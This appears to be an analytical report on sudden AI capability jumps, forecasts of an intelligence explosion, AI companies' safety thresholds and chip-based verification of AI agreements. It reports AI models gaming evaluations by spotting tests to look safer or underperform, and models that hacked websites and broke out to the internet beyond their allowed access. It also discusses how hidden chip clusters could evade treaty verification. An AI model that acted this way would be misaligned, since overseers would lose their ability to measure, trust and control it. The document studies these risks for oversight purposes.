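| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
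| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Its makers gave up accuracy and payload for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 | Aircraft range reached a threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | More than 100 | A valuable crossing and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and a huge project |
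| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Crossing an ocean requires very high speed |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Breaks were rare even though the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain them. On average, a trend had about one large, clear break per thousand years. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had even a ten-year jump. One covered chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other covered image recognition around AlexNet, the 2012 system that made neural networks popular.

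Jumps of more than a century of progress occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its job. Builders can push one feature a long way if they are willing to sacrifice others. The *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. An AI company that trained heavily for one skill could likewise produce a jump on one test without a similar gain in general ability.

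The survey is less reassuring about smaller jumps, because it included only those equal to at least ten years of progress. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as it did before 2024, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a gain of more than 100,000-fold. A jump of one or two years would be too small to be included, but it would remove most or all of the warning in the safety team's example at the start.

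Some of the breaks were also predictable. Aircraft had improved steadily since 1903, but their speed couldn't affect the transatlantic record until they had the range to cross an ocean. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have forecast the jump that missiles caused in 1957. AI research could have a similar threshold. If AI gradually improves at the last tasks that need people, the amount of research it can do alone may stay near zero and then jump. Researchers could see the jump coming by testing AI on those tasks, but not by counting fully automated projects.

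Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace suggests that the new rate may have been the more fundamental change, and the jump only its beginning.

### AI's own record

In September 2024, AI progress had a small break in trend when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a higher one, rising two to three times as fast, for reasoning models. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly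 cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers.

AI Impacts' method gives a rough estimate of the size of the 2024 break. Ordinary models had been gaining 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the record stood at 130 in June 2024. At that rate, it would have reached about 131.4 by September. The new o1-mini scored 136.6, about ten months ahead of the trend. The uncertainty in its score alone means the lead could be anywhere from three to thirteen months.

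In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview looked like a second break. How large a break depends on the comparison.

| Measure | Mythos Preview's position relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index, Anthropic's models only | About 5 months ahead |
| Cybersecurity tests combined by Epoch AI | About 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| Epoch AI's general index, all companies, using an outside estimate | About 1 month ahead |

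The first figure comes from Anthropic's calculation that the model scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. The last comes from an unofficial conversion of Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, reported by Todd. This conversion puts Mythos Preview at about 161. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had set the record at 158.6 a month earlier, and growth of 14 points a year would have raised it to about 159.8 by the time of Mythos. Sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

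Anthropic may have been catching up. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi describes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who found that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, with no acceleration in the industry as a whole. Zvi accepts the comparison between companies but still regards Mythos as a break from trend, because he thinks Claude should be judged against earlier Claude models. Both views can be true, since a company can suddenly improve faster than its own trend while closing a gap, even if the industry's overall pace stays the same.

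*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an estimate that Anthropic's Mythos was trained with about 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the long-term trend in the largest training runs predicts. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If Anthropic's earlier models were smaller than the industry trend would predict, Mythos was a return to that trend. But nobody outside the company has reliable figures for those models, and Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research done without much help from AI.

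Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was only about one point above the old trend. It arrived too soon to have benefited much from Mythos, so this result is weak evidence about whether Mythos sped up later research. It does show that the jump in one large model hadn't yet spread to the company's others.

The jump in cybersecurity was also uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests and found a clear advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known weakness, but mixed evidence of an advance in finding weaknesses. Companies using Mythos reported far more weaknesses than usual, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to search for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

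METR's later assessment makes a lasting acceleration at Anthropic more likely than a single lucky model. The evidence for an industry-wide acceleration is weaker. The record on Epoch's index rose by about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, which matches METR's estimate for all developers. But none of the models that Epoch scored in July beat the record, and extending the second period to the start of August lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

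METR's figures for the length of task that AI can complete have the same ambiguity. The usual series counts a task as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, said the newest models were roughly on the earlier trend if the required success rate was 80%. They added that the two series had previously moved together, so part of the recent rise at 50% could be noise.

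Mathematics is the best example of steep but continuous progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes the stages. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they struggled with school competitions, in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. Anyone could observe each stage, yet Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, says he didn't expect the result.

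### What the forecasts predict

Published probabilities for a jump look further apart than they are, because they refer to different events and conditions. The most detailed estimates are Davidson and Houlden's, in Forethought's study of how quick and big an intelligence explosion would be. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress within one year, and about a 40% chance of three years of progress within four months.

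These figures apply only after AI has fully automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons, and that the supply of chips stays fixed. A year of progress means the amount that chips and software together have recently produced in a year. Software supplied about half of that, so with a fixed supply of chips, it would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one.

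The simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and then lets progress accelerate or slow down. The three-year result depends more on the initial speed-up, which is how much a huge AI workforce helps at the start, than on whether progress then accelerates. If progress continued at its initial speed, the chance of a speed-up of at least six times would be 60%, almost exactly what the full simulation gives. The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. It includes Forethought's interviews with five researchers, whose guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. Ten years of progress in one year is harder to reach, because it usually needs both further acceleration and plenty of room for software to improve.

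The field took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. Making three years of such progress in one year would be extraordinary, but that standard is based on the slower pace of the early 2020s. On Epoch's index, reasoning models already gain more than twice as many points a year as non-reasoning models did, though they have had a growing supply of chips.

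The AI Futures Project predicts when AI will reach certain capabilities rather than how fast it will progress. Lifland and colleagues expected AI that could replace a company's researchers to arrive in 2027. In November 2026, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028 for AI that can replace researchers, and extending Anthropic's records of automation gives late 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because much of the data comes from one company.

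In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at 10–20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He named Christiano, the best-known defender of continuous progress, among those who believe more strongly than he does in an explosion based on software alone. Expecting such very fast change is consistent with Christiano's 2018 view, which was about the shape of the progress curve and not its date.

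Two other forecasts concern how long a transition would last. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of AI research to being able to do all of it in less than a year, and a 30% chance that this would take less than three years. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), gives a 25% chance that AI will go from the human range to clearly beyond it in less than a year, and a 50% chance that this will take less than four years.

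| Forecast | Event | Main condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | More than 3 years of progress in under 1 year | AI research fully automated, no pauses | About 60% |
| Forethought | More than 10 years of progress in under 1 year | The same | About 20% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | AI beyond any human expert before 2029 | No substantial slowdown | Over 50% |
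| Erdil | The same | None stated | 10–20% |
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of AI research in under 1 year | Human-level AI arrives by 2100 | About 10% |
| Astral Codex Ten | From human range to superhuman in under 1 year | None stated | 25% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates assume different conditions. Someone who accepts Forethought's 60% but sees only an even chance of full automation before 2029 would put the chance of that kind of acceleration at about 30%, between Erdil's figure and Kokotajlo's. None of these forecasters predicts a leap over a few days, which Yudkowsky's picture allowed. Forethought considers even a thirtyfold pace, averaged over a year, out of reach without a major change in how AI works.

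### How past forecasts have done

Most forecasts that can already be checked against events in 2026 underestimated progress. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. METR instead found that Anthropic's pace doubled in October. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts and Cotra's January forecast were also too cautious. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier in the year would have said it was most of a decade away.

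Extrapolating from the latest jump would have been a worse method. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if task length doubled every month after Mythos, then by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The article called this unlikely, and nothing close to it has happened. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours. As late as August, the *AI 2027* scenario had also seemed too fast.

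This record is a reason to distrust low probabilities of a sudden jump that are based on an expected slowdown. It is a weaker reason to accept the highest probabilities, since forecasters who revise their dates just after a surprise may overreact. The errors were also in forecasts of progress towards full automation, and nobody has yet been able to test a forecast of what happens afterwards.

A sudden jump in AI capabilities might not show up quickly in the economy. Even a very capable AI may take years to spread, because firms have to reorganise their work and people have to learn to trust the systems. Alexander expects adoption to take longer than the step from human-level to superhuman AI. If he is right, superhuman systems would exist while most employers were still adopting weaker ones. Slow adoption would then soften the economic shock without preventing the jump, and steady economic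 figures would not be evidence against one. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which is based on economic growth, could miss a jump inside a few companies.

### What would settle the disagreement

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil accepts that better AI would use those chips more efficiently, but he doubts there is enough evidence to expect the gains to continue through many factors of ten, as they would have to for ten years of progress to happen in six months. Kokotajlo thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not once research is automated, and that remaining weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data to learn, would then disappear fairly quickly. Evidence that AI labour was still speeding up research at a company short of chips would bring Erdil's estimate closer to Kokotajlo's.

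Patel's change of mind depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. Critics object that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that AI companies need methods that work, not new theory, and that persistent searching through known ideas can find such methods. He cites an AI researcher who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

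The analogy is weakest for choices that researchers can check only with a large training run. A good test would be whether research directions chosen by AI start to beat those chosen by the best human researchers when judged at full scale. If they did, that would also remove one of the last tasks that keep people involved in the research.

A sudden jump remains possible if some missing ability, such as learning continuously from experience, matters only past a threshold, as an aircraft's range does for crossing an ocean. Smooth benchmark scores can't rule that out. The historical record makes such a jump improbable in any particular year, and central estimates put AI's two candidates so far, in 2024 and 2026, at less than a year of progress each.

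Human decisions could matter as much as any of these factors. Kokotajlo and Forethought both describe a world where nobody slows down on purpose, so a high probability from either is partly a forecast of what companies and governments will choose. Patel says that Kokotajlo and Erdil agree their estimates aren't hugely different, and that even the lower one is high enough to require a plan.

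## Could a jump outrun AI companies' capability thresholds?

AI companies' safety frameworks are the most detailed plans for a fast acceleration, but a jump could outrun them. In 2026, progress at only about twice the earlier pace left Anthropic's reports and outside reviews months behind its models. By November, informed people disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

### From test to release

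Under these frameworks, a company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with its thresholds, puts the matching safeguards in place, and only then uses or releases the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

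Anthropic also analyses individual models, but it sets out its overall case in a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approve each report and decide how to respond. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

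The cycle works only if each round finishes before a much more dangerous model is ready. A Risk Report describes the company's models on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report follows six months later, the latest public information can be seven months old by then. If progress were twice as fast as before, seven months would bring what used to take 14 months. If it were ten times as fast, they would bring what used to take almost six years.

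Anthropic has a rule that shortens this gap. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public. But it may make that determination well after its staff start using the model.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubled pace of progress described earlier, the doubling must plausibly be due largely to automation, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

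In the policy's example, more compute and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute by nine each year. If the pace of progress doubled, they would multiply it by 81, because each year would bring two years of gains. Anthropic acknowledged that readers could have taken the February version of the policy to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar, and it clarified the wording in April.

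OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it, and at Critical it must also have them during development. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

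| Company | Threshold for the pace of progress | Threshold for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | An AI research scientist better than any human |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

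If progress became three times as fast, Anthropic's threshold would be met and OpenAI's would not. OpenAI's threshold for pace also takes a long time to confirm, and at five times the 2024 pace, three months of waiting would bring 15 months' worth of progress. OpenAI treats that threshold as a lagging indicator and the superhuman research scientist as a leading one, so its framework could still give an earlier warning. The word "substantially" in Google DeepMind's threshold allows the company to act early, but it also makes it easier to dispute whether the threshold has been met.

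### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Besides the staff survey's other weaknesses, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests, about Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered. However, Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April, so Opus 4.6 was no longer its best model by the time of METR's review.

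On 8 July, Anthropic revised the threshold again. It will not count the threshold as met if the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic reasons that AI may then only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, which gives less reason to expect acceleration. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway loop, but it also means that AI could take over most of the research without meeting the pace threshold, as long as something else, such as slower growth in compute, held progress back. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

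The second Risk Report came out on 14 August and described Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, although SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

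A few days before METR's review, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch its current models had not crossed the threshold but future ones might do so soon. On 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed it.

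This dispute is partly about measurement. The threshold of two is well inside METR's interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, so the data couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. A jump to five times the old pace would be much easier to recognise, but it would leave much less time to respond, because each month spent confirming it would bring as much progress as five months at the old pace.

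### When the tests run out

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated by the summer, so they could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR had the same problem with Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR stopped giving precise estimates in that range.

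Five tasks are too few to place a model above or below a threshold. Suppose a model can complete only 30% of such long tasks. If its results on the five tasks are independent, it has about a one in six chance of completing at least three, which would give it a measured success rate above 50%. More tasks would help, but long tasks are slow to write, and skilled people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. When the length of task that models can complete doubles every three months, a new set of tests may be useful for less than a year.

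As tests saturate, reviewers have to rely more on what the company tells them. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to try the model on a few tests. It based its assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This was probably a better use of the ten days than running many more tests, but METR could find mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning more easily than in its data.

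Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that suspects a test might behave better, which makes it look safer, or deliberately do badly, which makes it look less capable. Either would make a threshold less reliable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. If newer models are better at spotting tests, a company can't reliably detect a jump by comparing their scores with those of older models.

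Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's assessments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it could undermine them considerably, most of all if the model were dangerous, because it would then have the strongest reason to hide the danger. He accepts that examining a model's internal workings and closely monitoring its use by a small group of staff offer some reassurance. Both are harder for a model to fool than an ordinary test, but they take time.

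Automated research adds a further difficulty because AI systems may do much of the work behind a company's risk assessment. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers at this threshold consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments. Claude raised the concern that Anthropic might be training its models in ways that improve their alignment test results without making them safer. This criticism is useful, but a company would need other evidence before relying on a model's favourable assessment of itself.

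### Models at work before outsiders see them

A model can speed up research as soon as a company's staff start using it, even if the company never releases it. The August report revealed that Anthropic had such a model, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it and was not slowing development broadly.

A company's general capability index could rise only slightly while its models become much better at AI research, the ability that matters for the feedback loop. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, a gap Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 many general skills because it built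 the model for internal work.

Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, but outside reviews have come much later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which contains METR's comments on another part of the August report, was published 67 days after that report. METR's comments on automated research took 83 days. In the meantime, Anthropic published safety documents for two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR used much of that time for a far deeper investigation than a review of one report, so the delay also led to better evidence.

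The policy calls for outside comments within 30 days, but it requires a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's judgement that the speed-up was less than twofold therefore also affected whether it needed a full review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in any case, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR's investigation took place under a separate agreement.

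Even people inside an AI company can take a long time to notice that a safeguard has failed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions during one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of old records, which it began after a security incident at OpenAI. ai.rud.is reports that the company also overlooked an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Mistakes like these are survivable while models improve slowly. If progress were ten times as fast, an eleven-month gap would cover about nine years of progress at today's pace.

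### What happens after a threshold is crossed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the policy that took effect that day, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

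Anthropic still commits to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model has good safety measures, in which case it will delay until its own are at least as good. Both conditions require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors, and neither covers a close race in which some companies are careless. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but its executives would make that decision at the time.

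GovAI, which researches AI governance, calls the new reports valuable for transparency in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, although they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about the constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That is a fair defence of the change, but under the new policy, crossing the threshold guarantees more reporting and review, not a pause.

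Crossing the threshold would also call for safeguards that don't fully exist yet. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans "moonshot" research on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It recommends that the whole industry adopt protections strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing the models to cause a catastrophe. AI can speed up some of this work, such as reading logs and finding software flaws, but rebuilding secure facilities and agreeing on limits to executives' access would be much harder to accelerate.

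A company may also dispute whether a threshold applies. In July 2026, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown software flaw, got onto the open internet and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving control of a computer's operating system. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model has not technically crossed a threshold. That flexibility is sensible when progress is slow and people judge well, but a jump would force them to decide in a hurry.

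### Acting early

Companies can also apply a threshold as a precaution, before they are sure that a model has crossed it. While assessing a newer model than GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. A precautionary rule suits a jump much better than a rule that requires proof, because uncertainty then leads to stronger safeguards. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have treated its threshold of a doubled pace as reached by August, when it privately thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled.

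A company can also act early by leaving a safety margin between the level at which it starts to respond and the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's original policy used a sixfold buffer, which would last almost ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the company's example. At twice that pace it would last about five months, and at ten times the pace about one month. A margin that is normally generous could therefore run out before a company finished installing new safeguards.

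Anthropic removed the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. The same revision called for comprehensive tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months of improvements made after the main training run. Unlike a fixed calendar, the compute trigger makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. But at ten times the pace in Anthropic's example, tests would be due about every three weeks, and the company had already found that testing every three months left its teams too little time for thorough work.

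Forecasts can give more time than a fixed margin if the company acts on them. Anthropic's threshold already allows for this, since the company only has to "expect" a doubled pace to meet it. Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is easier to defend on that wording than on the measurements alone. The policy also suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but the July version doesn't set any for automated research.

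## Could software progress defeat agreements verified by tracking chips?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because its competitors might carry on. An international agreement could bind all of them if each side could check that the others were complying, and most proposals rely on tracking chips to do this. Better software weakens such agreements even at today's pace, because the same chips can train a more capable model every year. During a sudden capability jump, a cap on training runs set a hundred times lower than necessary could become useless in about 16 months, unless the agreement also slowed research.

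### Why count chips?

AI development depends on algorithms, data, skilled people and chips, and only the chips are easy to count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could still follow most new chips from the factory onwards.

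Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they draw. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a site in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They think a site with 100,000 is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Finding small sites relies on sales records, interviews with technicians and police powers, so it depends on help from a government that may itself be cheating.

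Inspectors who find a data centre can measure its power, heat and network traffic from outside, but these give only clues about what its chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could require cables fast enough to run a company's existing models but too slow to train new ones. They still wouldn't know what the models were being used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes a model's uses among the things that verification could cover, but inspectors can't determine them by counting chips.

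### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer trained and ran its declared models as it claimed, that those models meet the agreed rules, that the declared work accounts for all the activity in known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

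| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep secure records of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems, and states may distrust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work explains the chips' total activity | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
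| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A cheater would have to get past every layer, but could choose which of the four tasks to attack. The system is therefore only as strong as its weakest task. Software progress is likely to make the search for hidden chips the weakest, because it reduces the number of chips a violation needs.

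States could set up the verification layers that rely on people fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress on them. Automated research would weaken the layers that rely on people. If AI systems did most of the work, a secret project would need fewer staff, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers and fewer people who might contradict each other in interviews.

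The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller projects would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer computers. Network taps and security features in chips might work for checking small-scale use of the most advanced models, but neither is ready for that purpose.

### Capping training runs or capping capability

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval from United States and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22. For existing models, it would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. Owners would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster would be too slow for a banned run. Between 50 and 100 models had already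 exceeded the 10^24 cap by mid-2025. MIRI set it that low partly as a buffer against better algorithms.

Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would limit how capable AI models could become. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, below a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. Development would pause in the mid-2030s, when models were about as capable as the most gifted people.

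Plan A lets compute grow but limits algorithmic progress. A member of the project explains in the discussion of a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, that algorithms spread to hidden projects while chips don't. The planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a project using the untraced chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

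Tracing 98.5% of the world's chips could still leave many untraced if the total is very large. A commenter on the follow-up post quotes the project's median estimate that a secret effort could acquire the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection. If the work were divided perfectly among them, that many chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under a day. Plan A therefore can't keep today's capabilities from a secret effort of that size, and can only try to stop it from getting far beyond them.

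### A run that shrinks from 13,000 chips to 25

Suppose a dangerous capability needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP today. If software efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the same capability needs about 7×10^24 FLOP after 17 months. If progress accelerates as in the earlier worked example, with nine doublings in that time, it needs about 2×10^23 FLOP. The table converts these figures into chips, using MIRI's assumptions about the speed and price of an H100.

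| | Today | 17 months later, steady path | 17 months later, accelerating path |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s needed for a 90-day run | 13,000 | 900 | 25 |
| Price of those chips | $400 million | $30 million | $800,000 |
| Time needed on 1,000 hidden H100s | More than 3 years | 12 weeks | 2 days |

Today, the run needs a site that intelligence services could probably find. After 17 months on the steady path, it would need a smaller site, which MIRI is unsure they could find and which would be too small for the system Baker and colleagues describe. On the accelerating path, a cluster of 16 H100s, which its owner wouldn't have to declare, could finish the run in under five months.

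The potential harm from missing a site grows just as quickly. Today, inspectors could tolerate overlooking 1,000 chips, because they would have more than three years to correct the mistake before the run finished. At the end of the accelerating path, those chips could complete the run almost 40 times in 90 days, or train a much more capable model.

How long a fixed cap lasts depends on its margin, which is how far it is below the compute the dangerous capability initially needs. In this example, MIRI's 10^24 cap has a hundredfold margin.

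| Margin | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency doubles every 4.5 months | Accelerating path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 100-fold | 50 months | 30 months | 16 months |
| 1,000-fold | 75 months | 45 months | 18 months |

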